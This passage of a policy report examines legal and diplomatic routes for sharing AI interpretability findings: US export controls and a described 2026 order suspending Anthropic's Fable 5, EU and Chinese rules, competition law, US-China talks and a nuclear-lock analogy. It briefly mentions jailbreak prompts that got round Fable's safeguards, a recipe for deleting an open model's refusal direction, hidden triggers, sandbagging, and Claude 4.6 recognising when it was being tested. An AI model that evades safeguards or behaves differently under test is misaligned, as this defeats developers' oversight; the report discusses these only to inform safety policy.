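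None of this took practical effect, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of 12 May 2026, that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and still legally in effect. Lawyers often describe the rule as rescinded, but Commerce had told GAO that it had only begun the process of rescinding it. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the Bureau sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March.

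As of May 2026, an American company that sent the weights of a very large closed model abroad was relying on a Commerce Department press release. GAO concluded that the press release was a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it could take effect.

### The general rules on research

Interpretability depends more on older provisions of the Export Administration Regulations, which apply to all kinds of technology:

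- Published information (section 734.7) falls outside the regulations. This includes papers and code that anyone can obtain and pass on, and also a manuscript that its author sends to foreign co-authors or reviewers with the intention of publishing it.
- The results of fundamental research (section 734.8) also fall outside, provided that the researchers intend to publish them and have not accepted secrecy for commercial or national security reasons. The exclusion does not cover controlled technology that someone releases to the researchers so that they can do the work.
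- Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the US is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence (section 734.13). Permanent residents of the US do not count as foreign.

A company can send unpublished technology to most countries without a licence if the technology matches no entry on the control list. The exceptions are embargoed countries and organisations on the Entity List, a register of foreign bodies that Commerce considers a risk. Commerce added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, to the register in March 2025.

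Suppose a company in California wants to share its work on a closed model with a laboratory in Shanghai. Publishing a paper is the easy case, because settled law lets the company publish its method, findings and even code without a licence, and the laboratory may read them like anyone else. By the same reasoning, Anthropic could probably have published the transcoder for Haiku, so it more likely kept the transcoder private for commercial or safety reasons than because of export law.

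If the two teams are writing a paper together and intend to release the code with it, the exclusion for manuscripts should cover what they exchange beforehand, including unpublished code. If the company means to keep the code private, the regulations apply. Ordinary interpretability code probably matches no entry on the list, in which case whether the company can share it depends on who receives it. The structure of this test is settled, but each company has to classify its own code and bears the risk of misclassifying it.

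How the rules apply to an unpublished artefact made for a closed model is much more a matter of interpretation. The company keeps the artefact secret for commercial reasons, so the fundamental research exclusion doesn't cover it. The only control entry that might cover it is 4E091, which is not being enforced. GAO describes model weights as numerical parameters *within* an AI model, whereas a probe or a sparse autoencoder is a separate object trained afterwards. A transcoder is also separate, but it imitates the model's own blocks, so an official could argue that an accurate enough imitation amounts to a modified copy. The better reading today is probably that none of these artefacts needs a licence for an ordinary recipient.

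The foreign researcher's remote session is the most disputed of the four. In three advisory opinions (2009, 2011 and 2014), the Bureau treated remote use of software as a service, not an export, as long as the user receives no technology or source code. By that standard, a session that returns only answers or probe scores is not an export. A session that lets the researcher read the weights does give them technology, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that such access is probably a release. Access to activations falls between these two cases, because certain requests for them let a researcher copy weights. Blocking those requests therefore also strengthens a company's legal position.

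Bringing the researcher to California instead would not avoid the problem, because under the deemed-export rule, showing a Chinese citizen controlled technology in San Francisco is legally the same as sending it to China.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it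 switched both models off for everyone.

National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. In form it was a licence requirement, which Commerce can impose on a single company by informing it in writing. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

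1. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
2. A section of the regulations that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

Both grounds are open to challenge. The second concerns particular countries, but the order applied equally to Canadians, Germans and Russians. More important for research, the order treated use of a model over the internet as a release of controlled technology, contrary to the three advisory opinions. Mayer Brown notes that a bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought Commerce lacked that authority.

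Commerce's best argument for treating access to a model as a transfer is probably that a user could extract the model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training a rival model on the answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that this reasoning is weak. The regulations do not treat giving a foreign national object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, as a deemed export, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The Bureau has also written that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release.

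The distillation argument would be stronger for interpretability sessions than for ordinary chat, because activations carry more information than answers, and training a copy to match a model's activations is known to improve distillation. If a court accepted distillation as a ground for control, remote access to a model's internals would be easier to restrict on that ground than the service Anthropic had to withdraw.

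The government was concerned about Fable's safeguards, not research access. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon researchers had found prompts that got around the safeguards and made Fable identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic was a party to the dispute and this is its own account, though it adds that testers from Commerce's own AI centre judged Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

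On 26 June Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, and a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos. It left the restrictions on Fable in place, so for four days Anthropic's foreign engineers could use Mythos, the less protected version of the model, but not Fable, the more protected one. Commerce withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to future models. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the Bureau told Congress in July that no other agency had reviewed the order or needed to.

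A customer with employees in Canada had sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. But negotiations ended the order a week later without settling whether access to a model is an export. Anyone planning a long research project through remote access therefore has to allow for the possibility that Commerce will send a letter stopping it the same day. The UK's AI Security Institute, for instance, had tested Fable's safeguards before the launch, but as a foreign government body it would have needed a licence to continue.

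The order named the models but not the research on them, so publishing a paper about Mythos would presumably have remained legal. However, the foreign employees who might have written it could no longer access the model.

### China's rules on technology and data

China controls technology exports through a catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies, and has no single control on model weights comparable to 4E091. A company needs a licence to transfer a restricted technology abroad through trade, investment or technical cooperation. In 2020 the government added technology for personalised recommendations and for "AI interactive interfaces", including speech recognition and interactive understanding. The entries do not mention language models or interpretability, but an official could interpret "interactive understanding" broadly enough to cover a chatbot.

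In practice, Chinese organisations have shared their work much more freely than that wording would allow. Alibaba and DeepSeek publish their weights, and Fudan's artefacts are on foreign websites. The rules are more likely to matter for a private exchange, such as when a Chinese company sends an American laboratory the artefacts for a closed model under a cooperation agreement.

Data can be the larger obstacle, because interpretability researchers often need real conversations, which may contain personal information. The Fudan team, for example, needed them when it tested its autoencoders on a chat model. China requires a security assessment or another formal procedure for many transfers of personal information abroad, and an assessment for "important data", a category that regulators define sector by sector. Rules from March 2024 exempt data from international academic cooperation if it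 contains neither personal information nor important data. A team in China could therefore send feature labels and artificial prompts abroad fairly safely, and keep users' conversations in the country.

### The EU's power to demand access

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. Its AI Office may do so when a company's documents are not enough to judge whether it complies with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The power has applied since August 2026. It covers any provider, wherever based, that puts a model on the EU market, so an American or Chinese developer can't refuse on the grounds that its weights are abroad. The Commission can fine a company that denies access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

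The article allows access through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but doesn't mention weights or activations. That wording seems broad enough to cover an experiment on a model's internals, since some hidden behaviours don't show up in its answers, but a company could argue that a less intrusive test would be enough. The Commission may also appoint independent experts, so a university interpretability researcher could examine a closed foreign model.

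This right is for a regulator, not for scientific research. The experts must keep trade secrets confidential, so they could tell the Commission that a warning sign exists but not be free to publish how they found it. The Act, and therefore this right, also largely excludes models that a company uses only for its own research and has never put on the market, though some of the most worrying behaviour may appear in such models first.

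Article 92 could also conflict with the laws of the developer's own country. If Commerce's June order had still been in force in August, Anthropic would have needed a US licence to comply with a request from the AI Office to examine Fable. A Chinese developer might face a similar conflict, because China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval. Whether the AI Office counts as such a body is open to interpretation. In either case, the governments would have to agree on an exception.

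### What competitors may tell one another

Competition law applies even when no government objects to the export. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibit agreements between companies that restrict competition. Exchanging sensitive information can be part of such an agreement, and a good purpose does not by itself make the exchange lawful. Authorities worry most about information on future conduct, such as prices, planned capacity and release dates.

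A 2021 European Commission decision on diesel emissions shows where competition law can draw the line between cooperation and collusion. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million because they and Daimler had colluded over AdBlue, a fluid that cleans diesel emissions. The three had agreed on tank sizes and assured one another that none would clean emissions much better than the law required. The Commission did not object to their work on a common filler neck, quality standards for the fluid or shared software for dosing it. By the same logic, AI companies could develop a common interpretability tool, but they could not agree that none of them will examine a model more thoroughly than regulators require.

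Sharing information about cyber threats is a close parallel to sharing interpretability findings. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies can normally share such threat information, because it is technical and very different from information about prices or business plans. US law also directs courts to weigh the benefits of joint research rather than treat it as automatically illegal. But in December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The EU exempts many joint research agreements from its ban on anticompetitive agreements, but competitors qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25%, which the leading AI companies together would probably exceed.

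After the June order, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards) with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it unlocks, for how many tasks, how easily an attacker could use it, and how easily others could find it. Such a scale looks defensible under competition law because companies can use it to compare technical facts without deciding anything about their products. The partners also want to cover how developers should respond, which is still reasonable for an urgent repair but would become risky if they began to agree on when each of them may release a model.

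Sharing most interpretability findings carries little risk under competition law. The prompts, the measurements and the effect of deleting a direction describe how an existing model works, and competitors could hardly use them to coordinate prices. The sender should leave out plans for the next model, and can pass the evidence through an independent body that removes commercial details. Publication is safer still, because everyone receives the finding at once. The differential publishing that Hobbhahn and Chan recommended is harder to defend if the trusted recipients are the largest companies, since smaller developers could complain that their rivals are withholding a useful safety tool. Including any developer that meets published security conditions would greatly reduce the risk of that complaint.

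## What governments and scientists have agreed to exchange

US law lets researchers share most interpretability work with foreigners once they publish it, and governments can also agree to exchange unpublished material. The network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models), the talks between the United States and China, and the meetings of scientists from both countries have not announced any programme for exchanging interpretability tools or findings. But all three have used wording that could cover some of them.

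### The network of AI safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China was not a member. According to *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025), the participants promised to share with one another, "as appropriate": research findings, the results of domestic evaluations, approaches to interpreting tests of advanced systems, and technical tools.

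A probe for a dangerous behaviour could count as a technical tool, and the evidence behind it as a research finding. ("Interpreting tests" is about what a test score means, not interpretability.) But "as appropriate" lets each member decide what to share, so no institute can insist on seeing a tool that another has built.

The joint exercises of 2024 and 2025 assessed what models wrote or did. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in procedure changed the scores. Later exercises covered ten languages and AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The institutes could also have examined Llama's internals in the first exercise, because its weights are public and the National Deep Inference Fabric hosts the 405B model. Results from a shared probe would probably also have varied with small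 differences, such as which layer each team read, but the institutes could have learned this without revealing any secrets.

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The British institute does interpretability research, including work on detecting sandbagging from a model's activations. When it publishes that work, the other members get it at the same time as everyone else, including laboratories in China.

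### Thurnherr's three tiers

Thurnherr asks what the British and American institutes, which are closest to the leading AI companies, should tell the rest of the network. She expects sharing to build trust between the institutes and keep them from duplicating work. It could also bring their standards closer together, which would spare companies conflicting demands and give them less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules.

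If a piece of information would help in one of these ways, she asks two further questions about it:

1. Does it include sensitive proprietary material?
2. If it leaked, could it advance research on AI capabilities or increase risks to national security?

If both answers are no, the institute should share the information by default. If either answer is yes, it should withhold the information from the network for now, though it might still tell a trusted ally. If neither answer is yes but at least one is unclear, the institute decides case by case.

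Thurnherr would share some material by default, including evaluation standards, definitions of an AI incident, and testing software such as the British institute's Inspect platform. Preliminary research and detailed evaluation methods would be judged case by case, because a method for drawing out a dangerous ability also works for someone who wants to misuse it. She would withhold model weights, detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies, and test results for unreleased models. Once a model is released, its test results would also be judged case by case.

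She is cautious about this because an institute without legal powers depends on companies to give it access, and a company whose secrets are shared with nine other governments may stop cooperating. She expects this concern to fade if the institutes gain the power to compel disclosure, as the European Commission now has under the AI Act, though the Commission's duty of confidentiality would still limit what it could share with the network.

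Thurnherr does not discuss interpretability. The table below applies her two questions to it, and the answers are this report's own.

| What the institute has | Is it proprietary? | Could a leak advance capabilities or harm security? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods and code | No | No | Share by default |
| Artefacts for open-weight models | No | No | Share by default |
| Its own unpublished method for finding hidden triggers | No | Unclear | Case by case |
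| An unpublished general finding about how models work | No | Unclear | Case by case |
| A finding about a closed model that is already on sale | Unclear | Unclear | Case by case |
| A finding about a closed model before its release | Yes | Unclear | Withhold |
| Artefacts for a closed model | Yes | Unclear | Withhold |

Institutes hardly need a network for information they can share by default, since they could put it online. They gain most from an arrangement for material whose release is decided case by case. Suppose the British institute finds the warning sign for insecure code in a closed model that companies in all member countries use. It could send every member the instructions for building the probe straight away, and ask the developer before sending the scores for that model. Thurnherr leaves room for treating the two differently, because she says her categories are broad and that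 future work should split them up.

A probe recipe is often safer to share than the behavioural test it accompanies. The test has to make the model do something dangerous, whereas the recipe may only need a few harmless pairs of prompts, as it did for the sleeper agent. The exception is a recipe for finding the direction that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Anyone with the weights of an open model can use that recipe to delete the direction and stop the model from refusing.

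The second question is hard to apply because almost any general finding *could* advance capabilities, and some have informed new designs, as H3 and Engram show. Read strictly, it would require institutes to withhold nearly everything they learn about how models work. Thurnherr acknowledges the difficulty, noting that research which makes AI safer also makes it more reliable. The questions are only useful if "could" means something like "is reasonably likely to".

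Her scheme also leaves out the size of the benefit. Once the answer to a risk question is yes, the institute withholds the method, even if it might prevent a catastrophe. Under the inequality p × H > A, which weighs the harm avoided against the advantage lost, the institute would sometimes share such a method anyway. That seems the better rule for rare, very valuable findings, though a busy official will find it easier to answer two questions than to estimate three unknown quantities.

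### Talks between the United States and China

China is not a member of the network, so any exchange with its government has to go through other talks. The first US-China government talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, ended without a joint statement and led to no second round. Six months later, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans would keep control of nuclear launch decisions, but little else happened until 2026.

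Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the immediate aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, thought the two sides could share best practices, such as how to manage AI's effect on youth employment. He also suggested leaving arguments about chip exports to separate meetings to improve the atmosphere.

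The governments instead made AI part of their trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first round took place in September under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that during Xi's state visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

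InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the agreement, notes that the White House did not say which incidents would justify using the incident channel or what information each side would pass on. Those details will determine whether the channel could be used to share an interpretability finding. For example, if American researchers discovered a hidden trigger in a Chinese open-weight model before anyone had used the trigger, a channel only for accidents would not cover the discovery.

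If the channel also carried warnings, the Americans could send the developer the trigger and the model version. The developer could confirm the problem by typing the trigger in, so the Americans would not have to explain how they found it. A claim that a model tends to deceive would be much harder to pass on in a short message, because the recipient would need the method to judge it.

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides in the dialogue to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the nearest either government has come to putting interpretability on the agenda. Examining a model's activations is one way to evaluate it, but Bessent did not mention this method, and most testing before release relies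 on prompts and answers.

If the exchange does happen, interpretability methods, such as a method for building a probe, keep more of their value than test questions do. Test questions lose much of their value once the other side's developers can train on them. With a probe method, the recipient has to apply it to its own model with its own prompts, and the sender need not reveal which behaviours it looks for at home. But the method gives the recipient something new only if the sender has gone beyond published work, and the American side would then have to decide how much to hold back.

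### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole. The account does not mention testing models.

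The American side announced two results the next day. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included it. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

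Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. The announcement was still a change, because in September he had said he was reluctant to add any guardrails. It means little for interpretability until someone specifies whether the guardrails are rules for developers, joint tests or just shared principles.

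The published results therefore did not include the exchange of best practices that Bessent had described nine days before the meeting. The governments may still pursue it, since the dialogue between officials suits it better than an hour-long meeting between presidents. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next round of that dialogue and said the two teams had held several rounds of preparatory talks on its agenda and participants. Trump and Xi also expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

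Some outsiders want the dialogue to go further than comparing practices. Gilad Abiri argued in a Caixin opinion piece, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. Such a duty would make shared methods more useful, because each government would want to know how the other's companies had met it. It would also be much harder to agree on than an exchange of methods. Trump has said he opposes "globalist regulation" of AI, and an exchange would impose nothing on American companies.

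In the same week as the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. Bessent also said that America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An official with that view could still want to compare test procedures with China, but would probably be unwilling to send it anything from the case-by-case tier.

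### The scientists' meetings

Scientists in the two countries have been more specific about what they want to exchange. Since October 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin have convened the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of small meetings of Chinese and Western researchers. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval.

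At a meeting in Venice later that year, they called for funds to develop secure methods of checking a developer's test results. They hoped these methods might one day let one state verify another's safety claims. Interpretability could help, since a claim that a model lacks a hidden trigger is partly a claim about its internals. But the participants produced only a request for research, and left governments and donors to fund it.

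All four conveners also sit on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, a larger exercise that the government of Singapore organises. Its first conference was in April 2025 and its second on 18 and 19 May 2026. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the result of the second in July as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, as well as people from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and the EU AI Office.

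The organisers started from the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review backed by 29 governments. They circulated a draft to the committee and the participants and revised it over several rounds of comments. The text covers only technical research, and the organisers describe it as a scientific consensus, not a policy document. The contributors mainly exchanged views on which problems matter most, so a company could take part without revealing unpublished methods.

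The executive summary and the list of priorities for policymakers do not mention interpretability by name, but they include several problems that interpretability researchers work on. Bengio and colleagues ask for evaluations that still work when a model recognises a test, with secure access for independent outsiders. They also want developers to keep a model's written reasoning honest and readable. That reasoning is easier to read than activations, but reading it only helps if the model writes down what drives its answer.

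Their discussion of evaluations gives a good reason to examine activations too. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 frequently remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Two governments that exchange only behavioural tests could both be relying on tests that the models recognise. Interpretability tools might distinguish a model that behaves well from one that has detected a test, although the evidence that they add much to ordinary prompting is still mixed.

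#### Areas of mutual interest

Bengio and colleagues use the term "areas of mutual interest" for research and information that developers can share with minimal risk to themselves. They argue that developers have a common interest in preventing accidents, because an accident can do harm abroad and a few widely reported ones could turn the public against the technology everywhere. Their examples of what can be shared include certain verification mechanisms, standards for managing risk, and risk evaluations. Thresholds for unacceptable risk are another example. If two companies both decide that a model should not be able to give substantial help with a cyberattack, neither loses anything by telling the other its threshold.

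The list comes partly from Bucknall and colleagues, but it is more optimistic than their paper, which classed evaluations among the harder areas for rivals to cooperate on. The word "certain" partly accounts for the difference. The two sources are not independent, because Bucknall contributed in Singapore. So did Barez, whose survey of interpretability favours openness, and Casper was a lead writer. Their agreement is useful, but a sceptical government would want to hear from people who had not already argued for cooperation.

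Applying this idea to interpretability gives much the same result as Thurnherr's two questions. Published methods and artefacts for open-weight models are areas of mutual interest, as is an agreed way of reporting how much of a model a team has examined. Bengio and colleagues exclude sensitive intellectual property, which rules out artefacts for closed models. They also treat the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem. Open-weight models are therefore the easiest subject for joint work between American and Chinese laboratories, and Fudan, Alibaba and Google DeepMind have already published many of the tools for it.

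### Are the talks worth holding?

Sceptics make two opposing complaints about talks with China. One is that the talks reveal too much. An American expert who explains how to test a model also shows which failures worry the US and which it can't yet detect. Thurnherr adds that leaked evaluation results can steer a competitor towards research it would not otherwise have considered promising. The other is that the talks reveal nothing and produce only statements. The Geneva talks did not produce even a statement, and after Shenzhen neither government published details of what the presidents had agreed on AI.

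Both complaints can be right about different meetings. The Singapore Consensus is public, so it gives away almost nothing, and the US government could have learned most of its contents by reading it. Closed talks between officials carry more risk, but each side can also learn more from them.

Some former US officials stress that talks inform Washington as well as Beijing. American officials can learn which Chinese ministry is really in charge of AI safety, whether its delegates understand the technology, and what they consider dangerous. They can also learn from the delegates' questions. If the Chinese side asked detailed questions about how to keep a probe working after a model has been retrained, the Americans could infer that Chinese laboratories were using probes and having trouble with them. This argument is persuasive for a first round of talks but weaker for a fifth, because American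 officials would already have learned what is easy to learn.

How much either side gives away also depends on the subject. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the summit, told The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two governments may want to start with something relatively easy and build trust from there. He was contrasting farm trade with AI, but some subjects within AI are also easier than others. For example, the two governments could each apply the same published method to the same two open-weight models, one American and one Chinese, and compare the results. Any disagreement would have to come from how they applied the method, and neither would have to reveal anything about a closed model to find the cause.

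## Nuclear weapon locks: safety technology offered to an enemy

If the US government sent China an interpretability method, it would be sharing safety technology with a rival, as it has done before. In the early 1960s it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, coded locks that stop anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. In *Keep your enemies safer* (European Journal of International Relations, 2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared that decision with three later ones to find out why the United States shared safety technology in some cases and withheld it in others.

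### Why the United States built the locks

The Americans first worried about their own weapons. Around 1960 an inspection team visited NATO airfields in Germany and Turkey and found aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs, ready to take off, with foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the team asked the sentry in Germany what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off, he said he would shoot the pilot. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

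According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, two fears lay behind the locks: an ally seizing a weapon and "a psychotic attempt to fire one". President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to fit locks. The Executive Office of the President's *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (1962) outlines the plan, a crash programme by the science adviser Jerome Wiesner for the weapons in Europe.

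The US military resisted the locks at first. It accepted them because they allowed it to scatter its weapons in a crisis, making them harder to destroy or capture, without losing control of them. Even so, progress was slow. In 1981, almost 20 years after the programme began, simple mechanical locks still protected about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe.

### How the early locks worked

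The earliest nuclear weapon locks had three-digit combinations. Some blocked the space where the crew had to insert a component, and others blocked an electrical circuit. Later versions had four digits, so that two people could each know half of the code.

A 1961 memo by Agnew describes the electrical version of the lock. Engineers would put a small receiver in a hard-to-reach place inside the weapon and run a cable from it to a socket on the outside. The receiver would interrupt the arming circuits until somebody sent the right code through the socket.

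Four digits allow 10,000 codes. A thief who could enter one every ten seconds would try them all in about 28 hours, so the designers of later models limited the number of attempts and lengthened the code, eventually to 12 digits.

An engineer could explain the basic idea of the lock without describing how the warhead explodes. A Soviet designer who heard that the Americans had put a coded switch in the arming circuit could design one for a Soviet weapon, because he already knew his own arming circuit. Later locks were probably much harder to explain without describing the weapon. American designers buried them deep in the weapon and added a protective skin that ruins the weapon if anyone cuts through it, so a full account of the lock would have to describe some of the parts around it.

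### What the Soviet Union learned, and what it did

The United States told Moscow about the locks out of self-interest, because a Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could have killed millions of Americans or started a war that neither government wanted. In the inequality p × H > A, the harm H was enormous and the lost advantage A was close to zero, so even a small reduction p in the risk justified telling the Soviets.

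In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks in a speech at an arms-control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan. He explained what they were for but left out the engineering. Anyone could read the speech, including Soviet officials, and the US government did not need an agreement with Moscow to give it.

It is much less certain whether this changed Soviet practice. Podvig (2025) explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that the Soviet Union controlled its weapons differently. A special directorate of the defence ministry stored the warheads apart from the missiles and bombers, and would have brought them out only on orders from above. (Naval weapons were an exception, because the crew took custody of them once they were on board.) A Soviet commander in 1962 therefore had less need for a lock than an American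 commander with armed planes on an allied runway.

That changed in the second half of the 1960s, when the Soviet Union began putting missiles in silos with their warheads attached and handing them over to the crews. Soviet designers then worked seriously on preventing unauthorised launches. They aimed to make one about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. They also designed the launch systems so that, in peacetime, they physically could not carry out a launch order until the national leadership had sent a preliminary command. Podvig says that devices similar to the American locks came "much later" than the early weapons, and he traces the review of nuclear strategy behind the new command system to a dispute between Soviet missile designers. The Soviet work looks more like a response to a Soviet problem than to a speech in Michigan, although the speech may have helped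 someone already looking for a solution.

Accounts of the episode also disagree about basic facts. Ding places the transfer in the early 1960s, while others date the first American approach to 1971 and add that the Soviets weren't interested. The dates may be compatible, since a public speech in 1962 and a direct offer in 1971 are different events. Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, wrote in his memoirs that the Soviet Union never had such locks and relied on layers of people watching one another. The Soviet general Anatoly Gribkov implied that it had technical controls at some point. Reed's claim about the locks also contradicts Podvig's.

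The case is therefore good evidence that a government can share a safety technology with an enemy with little harm to itself, but it is weak evidence that the enemy will use the technology.

### Ding's explanation

Ding looks for the answer in the technology as well as the politics. If a safety device is simple, the sender can describe the idea and leave the recipient's engineers to work out the rest. If it is complex, the recipient also needs tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire by doing a job and cannot fully write down, such as which odd test results are harmless and which mean the design is wrong.

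People pass on tacit knowledge mostly by working together, which makes sharing it riskier. A security officer can check every sentence of an engineer's paper, but an engineer who spends a week with foreign colleagues has to answer questions on the spot, and some of the answers will be about the weapon. Ding argues that complex transfers therefore depend on scientists who already know and trust one another, while simple ones can succeed without such ties.

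His cases compare as follows:

| Recipient | Ties between the scientists | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | Few | Shared the basic idea of the locks |
| Russia, 1990s | Strong and growing | Shared technical help with securing warheads and nuclear material |
| China, 1990s | New, and soon broken off | Refused a request for lock technology |
| Pakistan, after 2001 | Weak | Gave diluted help: equipment and training, but no locks |

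The directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories visited one another in 1992, soon after the Soviet Union collapsed, and their staff later ran joint projects. In December 1994 the two governments signed an agreement on exchanging technical information about warhead safety and security. Much of the help was practical, such as better storage and better ways to track nuclear material.

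China asked about the locks in the 1990s, after the American ones had become far more sophisticated. The Clinton administration refused because it feared that China would learn too much about American weapons from the technology. American and Chinese weapons laboratories had begun their own exchanges by then, but these ended in the late 1990s amid allegations that China had stolen warhead designs.

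After the attacks of September 2001, the US government worried that terrorists might get hold of a Pakistani nuclear weapon. It spent about $100 million on helicopters, night-vision equipment, nuclear detectors and training. It also debated sharing the locks, but decided against it. The Pakistanis had doubts too, because an American lock might have contained a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. Shared interpretability code carries much the same risk, since it could contain a planted error, but it can be opened to public inspection, which was hardly possible for a warhead lock.

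Four cases with the same sender can't rule out other explanations. Russia in the 1990s was short of money and on good terms with Washington, so the governments might have cooperated even if the scientists had been strangers. With Pakistan, American officials also had to consider whether non-proliferation law let them help a country outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Still, politics alone doesn't explain why McNaughton gave his speech two months after the Cuban missile crisis, when relations with Moscow were very poor, while the refusal to China came in a calmer decade. Ding's theory can account for this, and the change in the locks is part of the explanation.

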